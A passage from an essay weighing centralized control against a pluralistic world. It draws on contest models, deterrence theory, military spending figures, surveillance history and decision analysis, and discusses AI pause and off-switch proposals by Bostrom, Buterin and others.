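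Suppose that, without a careful project, there is a 50 percent chance that a crisis leads to a panicked project, which has a 30 percent chance of becoming a tyranny. The total risk of tyranny is 15 percent. If a careful project has a 5 percent chance of becoming a tyranny and always prevents the panicked one, building it cuts the total risk to 5 percent. But if it prevents only a quarter of panicked projects, the total rises to about 16 percent. The argument for a careful project therefore depends on how likely it is to prevent a panicked one.

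American surveillance law gives some reason to doubt that a central authority can be kept from abuse. In 1978, after investigations into spying on Americans, Congress created a special court to approve wiretaps in national security cases. Weeks after the attacks of September 2001, President Bush authorized the National Security Agency to intercept some communications without the court's approval. In 2006 the court itself secretly approved the bulk collection of phone records. The 1978 safeguards did not prevent this surveillance, though they gave critics a legal standard to apply, and Congress ended that bulk collection in 2015. One country's experience can't settle the question, but a crisis may override safeguards that people built in calmer times.

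Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a first AGI project that becomes powerful enough to act as a world government. Forethought expects that if a private company led the project, its government would step in anyway with a project "set up in haste". It therefore sees advantages in a coalition of democracies with an interim charter that members must renegotiate after some years. If one member government turned authoritarian, the others could resist it.

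Forethought prefers democracies partly because of a survey in 24 countries. It found that 64 percent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join the project. But leaving out most of the world would confirm the fears Buterin described. An expiry date also protects people only if the members can still enforce it once the project is more powerful than any of them.

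Bostrom adds that even if a careful project increased the risk of totalitarianism overall, it might still be worth doing for the protection it gave against easy mass destruction. That depends on how likely such destruction is and how much one trusts the authority.

### How much the balance explains

Suppose a central authority would remove 90 percent of the risk that civilization is ruined this century, but might itself become a permanent tyranny. All three people in the table consider such a tyranny as bad as ruin. The last two columns show the chance of either disaster, found by simply adding the two risks.

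| | Risk of ruin without the authority | Risk that the authority becomes a tyranny | Total without the authority | Total with the authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anna** | 20 percent | 5 percent | 20 percent | 7 percent |
| **Ben** | 20 percent | 40 percent | 20 percent | 42 percent |
| **Clara** | 3 percent | 40 percent | 3 percent | 40.3 percent |

Anna and Ben agree about the offense-defense balance, but Anna wants a central authority and Ben does not. Clara disagrees with Ben about the balance but also rejects the authority.

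People who see similar risks from AI can still disagree about central control. In their interview, Buterin put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI at 8 or 9 percent and Wiblin at about 10 percent or slightly more, yet Wiblin was readier to accept central control. Bostrom doubts that protection will always be possible and Buterin is more hopeful, but both like systems that require several parties' consent. According to CriptoNoticias, Buterin has also proposed security cameras with open designs that process data only in specific cases, which is close to the safeguard Bostrom describes. Even a strong fear of abuse does not always lead people to favor decentralization. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* raises concerns about concentrated power but tentatively favors an international project.

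The offense-defense balance settles whether to support a central authority when the risk of ruin without one is very high or very low. With these numbers, Anna supports the authority if that risk is above about 6 percent, and Ben supports it above about 44 percent. Both would accept the authority if ruin were nearly certain, as in Bostrom's vulnerable world, and both would reject it if the risk were 3 percent. Between 6 and 44 percent, they disagree only because Anna trusts the authority more than Ben does. This range includes the probability of around 10 percent that Wiblin called almost "maximally inconvenient" for deciding what to do.

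People therefore consider such an authority because of the offense-defense balance, but among those who see the danger as serious though far from certain, much of the disagreement is about how far to trust it. Better safeguards could narrow that disagreement without any new evidence about weapons. If they lowered Ben's estimate of the risk of tyranny from 40 percent to 10, he would support the authority once the risk of ruin passed about 11 percent.

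## What permanent defensive competition costs

A world without a central authority avoids the risk of tyranny by that authority, but its members have to pay for their own protection every year, even when nobody attacks. Each power arms partly because its rivals do, so much of the spending cancels out. Independence may be worth a few percent of what civilization produces, but if defense takes most of it, a central order looks much more attractive, even to people who fear it.

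### What the world spends now

World military spending reached $2,887 billion in 2025, or $352 per person, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026). This was 2.5 percent of world GDP, the highest share since 2009 according to Arab News' *Global military spending rises 2.9 percent despite US decline over Ukraine freeze* (2026).

Military spending varies widely around the average. Switzerland spent 0.8 percent of its GDP, the United States 3.1 percent and Russia 7.5 percent. Ukraine, already fighting Russian-backed forces in its east, spent 3.7 percent in 2016. By 2025, three years after Russia's full-scale invasion, it was spending 40 percent. A country's modest spending is therefore a poor guide to what it may have to spend if a conflict escalates.

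These figures are only a rough measure of what pluralism costs. They include spending on wars already under way, with Russia and Ukraine accounting for 9.5 percent of the total, and on armies that some governments use mainly against their own people. They leave out private guards, computer security and the wages that conscripts give up. A world authority would also need its own forces, so unity would save only part of the money.

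According to Bostrom, the world had 70,000 nuclear warheads at the peak of the Cold War, and the Cold War's nuclear arsenals cost over ten trillion dollars. That is about three and a half years of world military spending at the 2025 rate, without adjusting for inflation. The two superpowers could probably have deterred each other with far fewer warheads, but each built more to keep up with the other.

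### A model of arms and output

Economists study this kind of waste with contest models, in which people spend resources to win a larger share of something. Gordon Tullock used one to analyze lobbying, and Stergios Skaperdas and others applied the approach to armed conflict. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) asked when a society with no government above its members can last. A later version (Hirshleifer, 2009) lists cases including states competing for the world's resources, Chicago gangs during Prohibition, and male elephant seals.

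In a simple version, *N* equal actors each have one unit of resources. Actor *i* spends *a*ᵢ on arms and produces 1 − *a*ᵢ. All output goes into a common pool, and each actor receives the share

*a*ᵢᵐ / (*a*₁ᵐ + *a*₂ᵐ + … + *a*ₙᵐ).

The exponent *m* measures the decisiveness of conflict. An actor with twice its rival's arms gets only slightly more than the rival when *m* is small, and nearly everything when *m* is large. The shares can also describe a settlement that the actors reach without fighting, by comparing their forces.

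Suppose everyone spends the same amount, *a*. Total output is then *N*(1 − *a*), and each actor receives 1 − *a*. An actor that spends a little more on arms gains and loses as follows:

1. Its share of the pool rises by *m*(*N* − 1)/(*N*²*a*) for each extra unit of arms. Multiplied by total output, this is worth *m*(*N* − 1)(1 − *a*)/(*Na*).
2. The pool shrinks by one unit, but the actor would have received only 1/*N* of that unit.

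Spending settles where the gain equals the loss, which gives

*a* = *m*(*N* − 1) / (1 + *m*(*N* − 1)).

| Decisiveness (*m*) | Share spent on arms, two actors | Share spent on arms, ten actors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 percent | 47 percent |
| 0.5 | 33 percent | 82 percent |
| 1 | 50 percent | 90 percent |
| 2 | 67 percent | 95 percent |

Spending on arms leaves everyone with the same share they would have had if nobody had armed. The waste grows with the number of actors because each one bears a smaller part of the output lost when it arms. A world of many powers would therefore spend ruinously on arms if all output could be seized.

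### How much safer property saves

Now let a fraction *s* of each actor's output be beyond anyone else's reach, so that only the rest goes into the pool. Extra arms win a share of a smaller pool, and an actor that cuts its production now bears the whole loss of the secure part. With two actors, the share spent on arms becomes

*a* = *m*(1 − *s*) / (1 + *s* + *m*(1 − *s*)).

If *m* is 1 and 80 percent of output is secure, each actor spends 10 percent on arms instead of 50. With ten actors, each spends 18 percent. When *m* is 1, the share never exceeds the fraction of output that others could seize, here 20 percent, however many actors there are. Strong protection thus removes most of the penalty for having many powers.

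Protection uses resources too, but it can be worth it. If two actors each put 5 percent of their resources into walls and locks that secure 80 percent of output, and then a tenth of what remains into arms, each uses 14.5 percent of its resources in total.

Defense dominance makes pluralism less wasteful in this model if it means that people can keep what they have. It helps less if it means only that defenders win most battles after both sides have armed heavily. The model covers seizure but not destruction, so a world where property is safe from seizure may still need to spend heavily on vaccines and clean air. This spending is less wasteful than an arms race because one country's air filters can also lower its neighbors' risk of infection.

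The security of output may also depend on how much attackers and defenders spend. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that in some conflicts, growing investment on both sides favors attackers at first and defenders later. Where that pattern holds, a costly period of competition could lead to lasting safety.

The model can also be used to infer how much output is secure from current military spending. Ten equal powers with *m* at 1 would spend today's 2.5 percent if about 97 percent of their output were secure. The 97 percent is not a measurement, because the model leaves out several other things that hold down military spending.

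Alliances can let each state manage with a smaller army, provided the other states join forces against anyone who tries to conquer a neighbor. *Stability in Anarchic International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1990) showed that a balance of power and collective security can preserve every state in at least one abstract world of self-interested states without outside enforcement. But alliances can also divide the world into two armed camps, which would restore much of the rivalry.

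Trade gives states something to lose from war, though it can also make them richer and so better able to arm.

Repeated dealings may matter most. Suppose two actors in the model, with nothing secure and *m* at 1, agree to disarm. If one cheats by secretly buying a few weapons, it could take both sides' output for a year, but both would then spend half their resources on arms forever. Each actor gets 1 a year by keeping the agreement, compared with 2 once and then 0.5 a year by breaking it. Keeping it is better for an actor that values next year's income at least two-thirds as much as this year's. But this calculation assumes that the victim survives and can punish the cheat by rearming, which a conquered state could not do.

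### When anarchy gives way to domination

Hirshleifer defines anarchy as a system in which participants can seize and defend resources without regulation from above. He regards it as a fragile spontaneous order rather than chaos. It can break down into hierarchy or into "amorphy", his term for a formless condition that lacks even the order of anarchy. Anarchy lasts only if fighting effort has strongly diminishing returns, which requires a low enough *m*, and if incomes stay above the minimum that participants need to survive.

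An example, which is not Hirshleifer's own, shows why the first condition matters. Two rivals always spend the same fraction of their resources on arms, and each year they divide everything according to the formula above. One starts with 10 percent more than the other. If *m* is 2, the ratio between them is squared every year, and after five years the stronger has 21 times as much as the weaker. If *m* is 0.5, the lead shrinks to about 0.3 percent over the same period. When conflict is decisive, a small chance difference in wealth can therefore lead to rule by one side, even if neither planned it.

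The survival condition limits how many independent actors there can be. With no secure output and *m* at 1, each actor keeps 1/*N* of what it could have produced in peace. If an actor needs a fifth of its potential peacetime output to survive, there can be at most five actors. If *m* is 0.5, there can be nine.

A pluralistic order with bad enough technology would therefore be temporary as well as poor. The free powers would be more likely to shrink in number, until one ruled or the few left could afford to remain, than to waste most of their income on arms forever.

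### The price of deterring a neighbor

In the contest model, arms only change how actors divide output. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) models two states that choose in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. They can cooperate by limiting their forces, but each must keep enough arms that the other still prefers peace to war. Fearon calls this the "war constraint". The arms that states buy to satisfy it are a measure of what anarchy costs them in peacetime.

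Fearon's main point is that arms spending creates a need for more arms. Heavy spending leaves a state less to enjoy in peacetime, which makes a war that would end the rivalry more tempting. Both sides then need still more arms to deter each other. In the usual account of the security dilemma, peaceful states arm because they are unsure of each other's intentions, but the problem Fearon describes arises even when they know those intentions fully.

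A worked example shows how large the effect can be. Two very patient states each produce 1 a year and spend a share *a* of it on arms. Either could suddenly put everything it has into an attack. The winner would take the loser's output permanently and need no more arms, but war damage would cost it 0.5 a year, leaving 1.5. If an attacker needs *k* times the defender's arms for even odds, a full-strength attack succeeds with probability 1/(1 + *ka*). Peace holds if

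1 − *a* ≥ 1.5 / (1 + *ka*).

| Arms an attacker needs for even odds | Share each state must spend to keep the peace |
|---|---|
| 20 times the defender's | 2.7 percent |
| 10 times | 6 percent |
| 5 times | 16 percent |
| 4 times | 25 percent |
| 3 times | No amount is enough |

If arms did not make peace less attractive, 12.5 percent would be enough in the fourth row, so Fearon's feedback doubles the required spending. In the last row, the feedback makes peace impossible. Soldiers traditionally say that an attacker needs a three-to-one advantage. Most definitions would count that as defense dominance, yet in this example no level of military spending keeps the peace at that ratio. The example is harsh because a real defender would often notice the preparations and respond. It still suggests that a pluralistic world needs a large defensive advantage to stay safe at low cost.

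Germany in the 1930s shows how arming can make peace harder to afford. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, a paper by Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, citing the historian Adam Tooze, reports that military spending rose from 1 percent of national product in 1933 to 20 percent in 1938. Many German cities were rationing butter and meat in 1935. A senior army administrator warned that completing the rearmament program without going to war would leave a large industry with too few orders. Hitler wanted conquest anyway, so economic pressure did not cause the war, but it made turning back more costly.

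### When a greater advantage for attackers leaves states better off

Bressler, Trager and Dafoe extend Fearon's model to cover what happens after deterrence fails. In a preprint that had not been peer reviewed when they posted it, they find that welfare follows a U shape as attack gets easier. States do best when defense has a large advantage. They do worst in the middle, where they spend heavily on arms and any war is long and destructive. Once states are at war and attackers already have the advantage, making attack even easier raises welfare.

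The first reason is that wars become shorter as attacking gets easier, because each operation is less likely to end in stalemate. In the model, a war takes 11 operations on average if an attacker needs ten times the defender's arms for even odds, 2 if it needs the same number, and 1.1 if it needs a tenth as many. The second reason is that wars become less total. When striking first largely decides the outcome, an extra division adds little, so states put less of their wealth into the fight.

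Napoleon's campaigns fit the pattern fairly well. He invaded Austria with 210,000 men and occupied Vienna in just over two months, then invaded Prussia with 160,000 and took Berlin in 19 days. Both countries had good roads and rich farmland where his army could feed itself. Russia lacked these, so in 1812 he spent months assembling 685,000 men, and he lost most of them in the campaign.

In the model, a sudden gain for attackers can leave states better off than an expensive armed peace, because the resulting war ends the rivalry and the survivor no longer needs arms. The paper's examples are Japan, where siege cannon helped end more than a century of war among local lords by 1600, and China, which the first emperor conquered in nine years after two and a half centuries of fighting.

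This is weak support for choosing unification by conquest. The model adds up the resources of both states and assumes the loser receives nothing from then on. It leaves out how the winner governs. China's first imperial dynasty collapsed about fifteen years after it unified the country, and civil war returned. Leaders also tend to overestimate how easy it is to attack, as Germany's did in 1941 and Iraq's did in 1980. The paper itself stresses that strong defense is best and that voluntary federation is better than war. The model's result also fails when the losses from winning exceed the gains, as they would in a war between nuclear powers that can retaliate.

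### Racing for territory

Even if every owner can protect what it has, rivals can still waste resources competing for what nobody owns yet. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Robin Hanson modeled colonists spreading from star to star without common rules. At each stop they choose how long to build before launching new ships, how many to launch and how fast to send them. The colonists at the frontier will be descendants of those whose choices helped them spread fastest, regardless of what most people wanted. They may use up what they find to move on, leaving much less for anyone to live on.

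The contest formula gives a rough idea of the waste. If *N* rivals compete for an unclaimed prize and their chances depend on spending in the same way as before, together they spend a fraction *m*(*N* − 1)/*N* of its value. If *m* is 1, two rivals together spend half the prize's value, and ten spend 90 percent.

Competing over speed takes a lot of energy. Accelerating a kilogram to 99 percent of the speed of light takes 4.7 times as much energy as accelerating it to 90 percent, and gets it there only 9 percent sooner. Even a single owner would have some reason to hurry, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying distant galaxies out of reach. Rivals would go faster still, because each also wants to arrive before the others.

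Defense dominance makes this problem worse, because arriving first is worth far more when no later arrival can take the territory away. Strong defenses therefore let owners spend less on protecting the territory they already hold, but give everyone more reason to compete for territory that is still unclaimed.

Rivals could avoid the race by dividing the territory before anyone leaves, perhaps through the kind of auction MacAskill discusses. They would not need a singleton if they could enforce the agreement themselves. But a cheat who had already settled another party's star system would be very hard to remove, so enforcement would work better near home, where the parties could inspect ships before launch. Hanson's argument depends on many colonists acting independently, so a few powers that trusted one another's inspections might avoid most of the waste.

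### What a central order costs

A central order could avoid much of this spending on arms and races, but it would have running costs of its own, most visibly for policing. At the price Bostrom supposes, universal surveillance would cost just under 1 percent of world GDP. Permits, inspections and false alarms would also take up people's time, which would not appear in a budget. If they took ten minutes of everyone's day, that would be about 1 percent of waking hours.

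People would also compete for control of a world government. Suppose it can move a fifth of world output from one group to another, and ten factions fight over that power with *m* at 1. By the contest formula, they would spend 18 percent of output competing for it, as much as ten independent countries that could seize a fifth of one another's production. Lobbying is usually less decisive than war, so the real figure should be lower. But a world government saves resources only if its constitution protects most property from the winning faction, much as strong defenses protect the property of independent states from one another.

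A central authority can also reduce experimentation. If each government independently has a 10 percent chance of trying some unpopular but valuable idea, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one of twenty governments will try it. The others can then copy it. When Portugal refused to pay for Columbus's voyage, he could turn to Spain. China's captains had no rival court to approach when the imperial court ended its ocean expeditions in the fifteenth century.

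Twenty governments are also much more likely than one to include a government that tries something catastrophic. Independent experiments are valuable when a failure harms mainly those who chose it and others can stop in time, but they are a liability when one failure can ruin everybody. A central authority could try to keep the benefit by letting its regions run different policies, but it would have to tolerate results that embarrassed it.

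Over long periods, slower growth could cost more than military spending. If a central order lowered economic growth from 2.1 to 2 percent a year, the loss would equal today's military burden after about 26 years and reach 10 percent of output after about 108. Nobody knows whether it would have this effect. Ending military competition would free money for investment, but it would remove a pressure that has led governments to fund jet engines, satellites and early computers.

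Once civilization reaches technological maturity, slower discovery will only have delayed its gains, whereas a military burden of 10 percent would continue for as long as the rivalry did. The long-run cost of pluralism therefore depends less on what governments spend now than on how much of their wealth the offense-defense balance at maturity would require them to spend on their militaries.

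## How to choose before the long-run balance is known

Nobody yet knows how much a mature civilization would have to spend on defense, or whether any amount would be enough. People will probably have chosen or drifted into some political order long before they find out. Bostrom describes how a society could move gradually toward almost complete surveillance without any great shock, because each new kind of monitoring helps someone target advertisements, stop child abuse or suppress political opponents. A world of many powers can also arise by default, if dangerous tools spread so widely that no authority could collect them.

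Either mistake could be permanent. A central authority created to stop a weapon that turns out to be impossible might become a tyranny that nobody can remove. If the weapon is possible and there is no defense against it, a free world might not survive long enough to create such an authority.

### How much warning to expect

Bostrom doubts that there would be time to wait until a particular danger appears and then build whatever can stop it. He imagines that a leading biology laboratory publishes an article and, a week later, a popular blogger explains how anyone could use the result to cause mass destruction. Governments might have only hours or days to respond. A system like his High-tech Panopticon would take many years to build, even without counting the time needed to win political support, so it could stop the attack only if it had been built before anyone knew of that particular danger.

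International agreements are slow too. Governments have to explain why they want an agreement, answer objections, settle the details and set up institutions. One country's refusal can cause decades of delay, and by the time it agrees, another may have changed its mind. During the Cold War all sides accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Bostrom adds that safeguards could even be needed before a danger is widely recognized, because some dangers are easy to deny and others are too dangerous to explain in public.

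He also mentions the success of the Montreal Protocol, under which governments phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. They signed it in 1987, two years after scientists reported a hole in the layer and thirteen years after chemists first warned of the danger. That was quick for a treaty, but a response that slow would come too late for a threat that arrives in days.

The timing argument is strong for a weapon that one person can make from common materials as soon as the method is public. It is much weaker for weapons that require large factories or rare materials, because rivals may notice the preparations years in advance. Bostrom gives no estimate of how many future dangers would arrive suddenly.

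### Building the system and leaving it off

As a compromise, Bostrom suggests that governments could develop the ability to watch everyone and intercept attackers, but at first use very little of it. The capacity would then be ready for an emergency, and daily life could stay much freer than under full surveillance.

Bostrom acknowledges the main objection and quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines cameras in every home that officials may switch on only with a warrant. Officials might obey the law for many years, but the cameras would be hard to dismantle and would still be there if someone panicked, malicious or too sure of their own judgment took power. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and agrees that building such a system is risky even if nobody intends to use it that way.

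The objection is serious because building a surveillance system is slow and visible, which gives opponents years to organize, while switching on a finished one could take an afternoon. Requiring several independent parties to approve activation would help prevent abuse, but it would also slow the response to a real attack.

Suppose that warnings last three days on average, and that the chance that one lasts longer than *T* days is e^(−*T*/3). A system that takes one day to activate would be ready in time in 72 percent of emergencies. One that takes four days would be ready in 26 percent, and one that takes a week in 10 percent.

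An unused system may also fail when people need it. Bostrom notes that design flaws may show up only after a period of normal operation, and a system held in reserve operates very little. Drills would expose some flaws, but they would also give the operators practice at watching everybody.

Buterin's soft pause for AI hardware is also a capability held in reserve, and in *d/acc* he argues that merely having it would do developers little harm. Barnett and Scher likewise want governments to build their Off Switch before the political will to use it exists. They think it should be uncontroversial, even among people who see no need to stop now, that humanity ought to be able to stop AI development if it decides to. That is reasonable, but people who agree that someone should have a switch may still disagree about who should have it. A switch for data centers would at least be far less useful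 to a tyrant than cameras in every home.

### The cost of acting too early

Some people who want to slow AI argue that governments can only respond too early or too late, and that too late means everyone dies. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that an ideal world government could err on the side of acting early, but that in real politics anyone who acts too early has "cried wolf" and convinced many people to hate them. He thought the public might be more willing to support serious measures later if governments built expertise first.

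Most alarms about a new means of mass destruction could be false. Suppose one has a 1 percent chance of appearing in any given year. A monitor detects it 90 percent of the time when it appears, and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of the other years. Only about 15 percent of the monitor's alarms would be real. A government that imposed emergency rule after every alarm would usually be wrong, and after a few mistakes the public might ignore a real one. If the government waited for two independent monitors to agree, about 77 percent of alarms would be real, but it would miss 19 percent of real dangers instead of 10 percent.

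Buterin's point is compatible with Bostrom's, because having a capacity is different from using it. The distinction is clearer for some capacities than for others. Manufacturers could add security chips to data center hardware without most people noticing, but people would notice cameras being installed in every home, and a government that tried this would lose much of the trust it might later need.

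### A worked example

Let *p* be the probability that offense dominates once technology matures, meaning here that a world of many free powers would be ruined. That ruin and a permanent tyranny each count as a loss of 1. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

Staying plural loses *p* on average. Centralizing now carries a 30 percent risk of tyranny and leaves a tenth of the risk of ruin, so it loses 0.3 + 0.1*p*. It is the better of the two only if

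*p* > 0.3 + 0.1*p*, or *p* > 1/3.

A third choice is to build a standby capacity, which costs 0.05, including the risk that someone abuses it. If offense turns out to dominate, governments activate the capacity in time with probability *w*. They then face the same losses as a centralized order in an offense-dominant world, 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. If they fail to activate it in time, they lose 1. The average loss is

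0.05 + *p*(0.4*w* + 1 − *w*) = 0.05 + *p*(1 − 0.6*w*).

If *p* is 1/3 and *w* is 0.7, standby loses 0.24, while the other two choices lose 0.33 each. If *w* is below 0.25, standby is the worst of the three, because people pay for a dangerous system that is usually activated too late. If warnings last three days on average, governments would have to activate standby in about a day for *w* to reach 0.7. *w* would fall below 0.25 if they took a little over four days.

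With *w* at 0.7, standby is best when *p* is between about 12 and 52 percent. Staying plural is best below that range, and centralizing now is best above it.

The answer also depends heavily on the risk of tyranny. The table keeps *p* at 1/3 and *w* at 0.7 and assumes that activating the standby system brings the same risk of tyranny as centralizing now.

| Risk that central authority becomes a tyranny | Loss from staying plural | Loss from centralizing now | Loss from standby |
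|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 30 percent | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 50 percent | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| 80 percent | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.36 |

Centralizing now is best if the risk of tyranny is below about 18 percent, standby is best between 18 and 69 percent, and staying plural is best above that.

Standby looks good partly because the example assigns only a small loss to keeping the system on standby. With the original 30 percent risk of tyranny, standby loses its advantage if that loss exceeds 0.14. The example also assumes that nobody activates the system by mistake. A 20 percent chance of mistaken activation in a world where defense wins would raise the total loss from 0.24 to 0.28.

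Someone who finds it meaningless to put a number on *p* can directly compare the losses in the two possible worlds, shown below with the original figures.

| | If offense dominates | If defense dominates |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay plural** | 1 | 0 |
| **Centralize now** | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| **Standby** | 0.63 | 0.05 |

A person who wants to minimize the worst possible loss should centralize now, because the loss is then at most 0.4. A person who wants to minimize the largest possible regret, the difference between their loss and the loss from the best choice, should choose standby. Standby's largest regret is 0.23, compared with 0.3 for centralizing now and 0.6 for staying plural. Both rules are reasonable but they lead to different choices, so a person who declines to estimate *p* still has to decide which rule to use.

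### What waiting is worth

Economists have studied a similar problem in environmental decisions. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry published related work the same year. The OECD defines "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

Suppose a dam would bring benefits worth 100 but permanently flood a valley. The valley is equally likely to be worth 40 or 140, and scientists will soon find out which. Its average value is 90, so building now gains 10 on average. If the government waits, it will build only if the valley is worth 40, which gives it a 50 percent chance of gaining 60, or 30 on average. Waiting therefore gains 20 more than building now, before subtracting any loss from the delay, and is the better choice if that loss is less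 than 20.

Centralizing and staying plural can both have irreversible results. People may be unable to remove a central authority once they create it, whereas a pluralistic world can still centralize later. That would be a good reason to stay plural for now if such a world were certain to survive the wait, but it may not survive if offense dominates.

Environmental economists face this problem too, because a policy against pollution can have costs that can't be recovered. *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Timing* models both permanent environmental damage, which is a reason to act sooner, and unrecoverable policy costs, which are a reason to act later. The economist Sims notes in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* that policy costs and political inflexibility often have the larger effect. This work shows that irreversibility alone does not favor either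 side, but Sims's finding does not apply to the choice of a world order, where the possible losses are extinction and permanent tyranny.

The earlier example can show how long waiting is worthwhile. Suppose *p* is 70 percent, so that centralizing now loses 0.37 and staying plural loses 0.7. Research will eventually reveal the true balance, after which people will centralize only if offense dominates. Let *H* be the chance that, in an offense-dominant world, ruin comes before the answer. Waiting then loses

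0.7 × (*H* + 0.4(1 − *H*)) = 0.28 + 0.42*H*.

Waiting for the answer is better than centralizing now if *H* is below about 21 percent. That allows a wait of about 24 years if the yearly risk of ruin is 1 percent, but less than five years if it is 5 percent.

Waiting helps only if people learn something from it, and they may not. Nielsen imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium grains, each covered by a thin layer of magnesium oxide. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would hardly know what fire was. But a little oxygen and an intense spark could ignite the magnesium, which burns hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and release more oxygen, so the fire could spread across the planet. The inhabitants might have centuries of evidence that their world was safe, and discover the danger only when they understood enough chemistry to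 start the fire.

Sometimes people can learn about a danger only by getting closer to it. Some who favor a pause in AI development want it to begin only when tests show that a system has reached a dangerous level of ability. This would let researchers study more capable systems before the pause, and nobody would have to give up current work immediately. Others answer that treaties take years to negotiate, so governments would have to begin negotiating long before a system reached that level. Governments can reconcile these positions by starting negotiations now on a pause that test results would trigger.

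### What a prudent interim policy would contain

It is safest to start with defenses that are useful whichever way the balance turns out, such as the outbreak monitoring and air filters that Bostrom and Buterin both support. In *d/acc*, Buterin observes that technologies that help people survive often help them thrive. Solar panels and batteries, for example, support clean economic growth and can power a village when the grid fails, so money spent on them is not wasted if no attack comes.

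Nielsen points out that markets supply too little safety because much of the benefit goes to people who do not pay for it. He suggests considering a tax on AI companies for the harm they cause, but notes that future harms complicate such a tax, as they do a carbon tax. This kind of tax suits an uncertain period because a government can raise, lower or abolish it as the evidence changes.

Emergency powers should have expiry dates because the risk of abuse accumulates. If a standby system has a 0.15 percent chance of abuse each year, the chance of abuse is about 1.5 percent over a decade and 14 percent over a century. In the worked example, the benefit of having the system easily outweighs a 1.5 percent risk, but a 14 percent risk cancels that benefit.

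Governments should also publish in advance what evidence would trigger each measure and what evidence would end it. People can agree on such rules more easily before they know whom the rules will hurt. A weak warning could lead to a step that is easy to undo, such as suspending one type of experiment for a month, while drastic measures would require several independent signs. This would reduce the harm from false alarms while still letting governments act on early evidence. But companies can stay just below a published threshold, and a precise biological trigger might reveal a dangerous method. Officials may therefore have to publish the general rule and show the details only to independent reviewers.

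Research on the long-run balance could be unusually valuable. In the worked example with *p* at 1/3, the better choice between staying plural and centralizing now has an average loss of 0.33. Suppose a study identifies the true balance with 80 percent reliability, and people centralize only if it points to offense dominance. The average loss then falls to 0.21, which is lower than with the standby system, and the study does not give anyone power over others.

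No such study exists yet, and some versions would be dangerous. Nielsen calls simple, immensely destructive methods that would be nearly impossible to govern "recipes for ruin". He admits that many scientists, including himself, are tempted to prove that such recipes exist, and he thinks they should resist. Researchers can avoid much of this danger by studying the limits of protection, such as how far clean air could reduce infection, before studying how destructive an attack could be.

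### Temporary powers that become permanent

The strongest objection to any interim policy is that temporary arrangements tend to become permanent. People build careers around them, other agencies find new uses for them, and the public gets used to them.

An expiry date is weak protection if renewal is routine. The Patriot Act, which Congress passed in 2001, set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent, and it repeatedly extended the other two until they lapsed in 2020. A power granted for five years at a time, with a 90 percent chance of renewal each time, lasts 50 years on average, compared with ten years if renewal requires broad agreement and succeeds half the time.

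Temporary powers do sometimes end. Britain introduced identity cards in 1939 and kept them for almost seven years after the Second World War. In 1951, after a driver refused to show his card, a judge criticized the police for routinely demanding them. The government abolished the cards the following year. Ending them took an independent court and a government that had to face voters, and a world authority might control both.

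The halt that Barnett and Scher propose could be hard to end for a different reason. It would have no fixed end date, lasting until AI researchers had justified confidence that progress could resume without catastrophic risk. People could disagree indefinitely about whether the evidence was good enough. Barnett and Scher also argue that an Off Switch would help against terrorism and other disruption. That may attract wider support initially, but it also gives more groups a reason to keep the system after the original danger has passed.

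Doing nothing can also become hard to reverse. Each year without limits on DNA synthesis machines, private laboratories could acquire more of them, and companies that depend on selling them would oppose later controls. A government that waits to keep its options open may therefore lose the chance to impose limits when it is easiest.

Some controls would weaken on their own. Buterin's hardware pause would become less effective as laptops caught up with supercomputers. This limits how long the pause could protect anyone, but also how long someone could abuse it, unless they extended it to laptops. A camera network has no such limit, because its owners can keep replacing the cameras.
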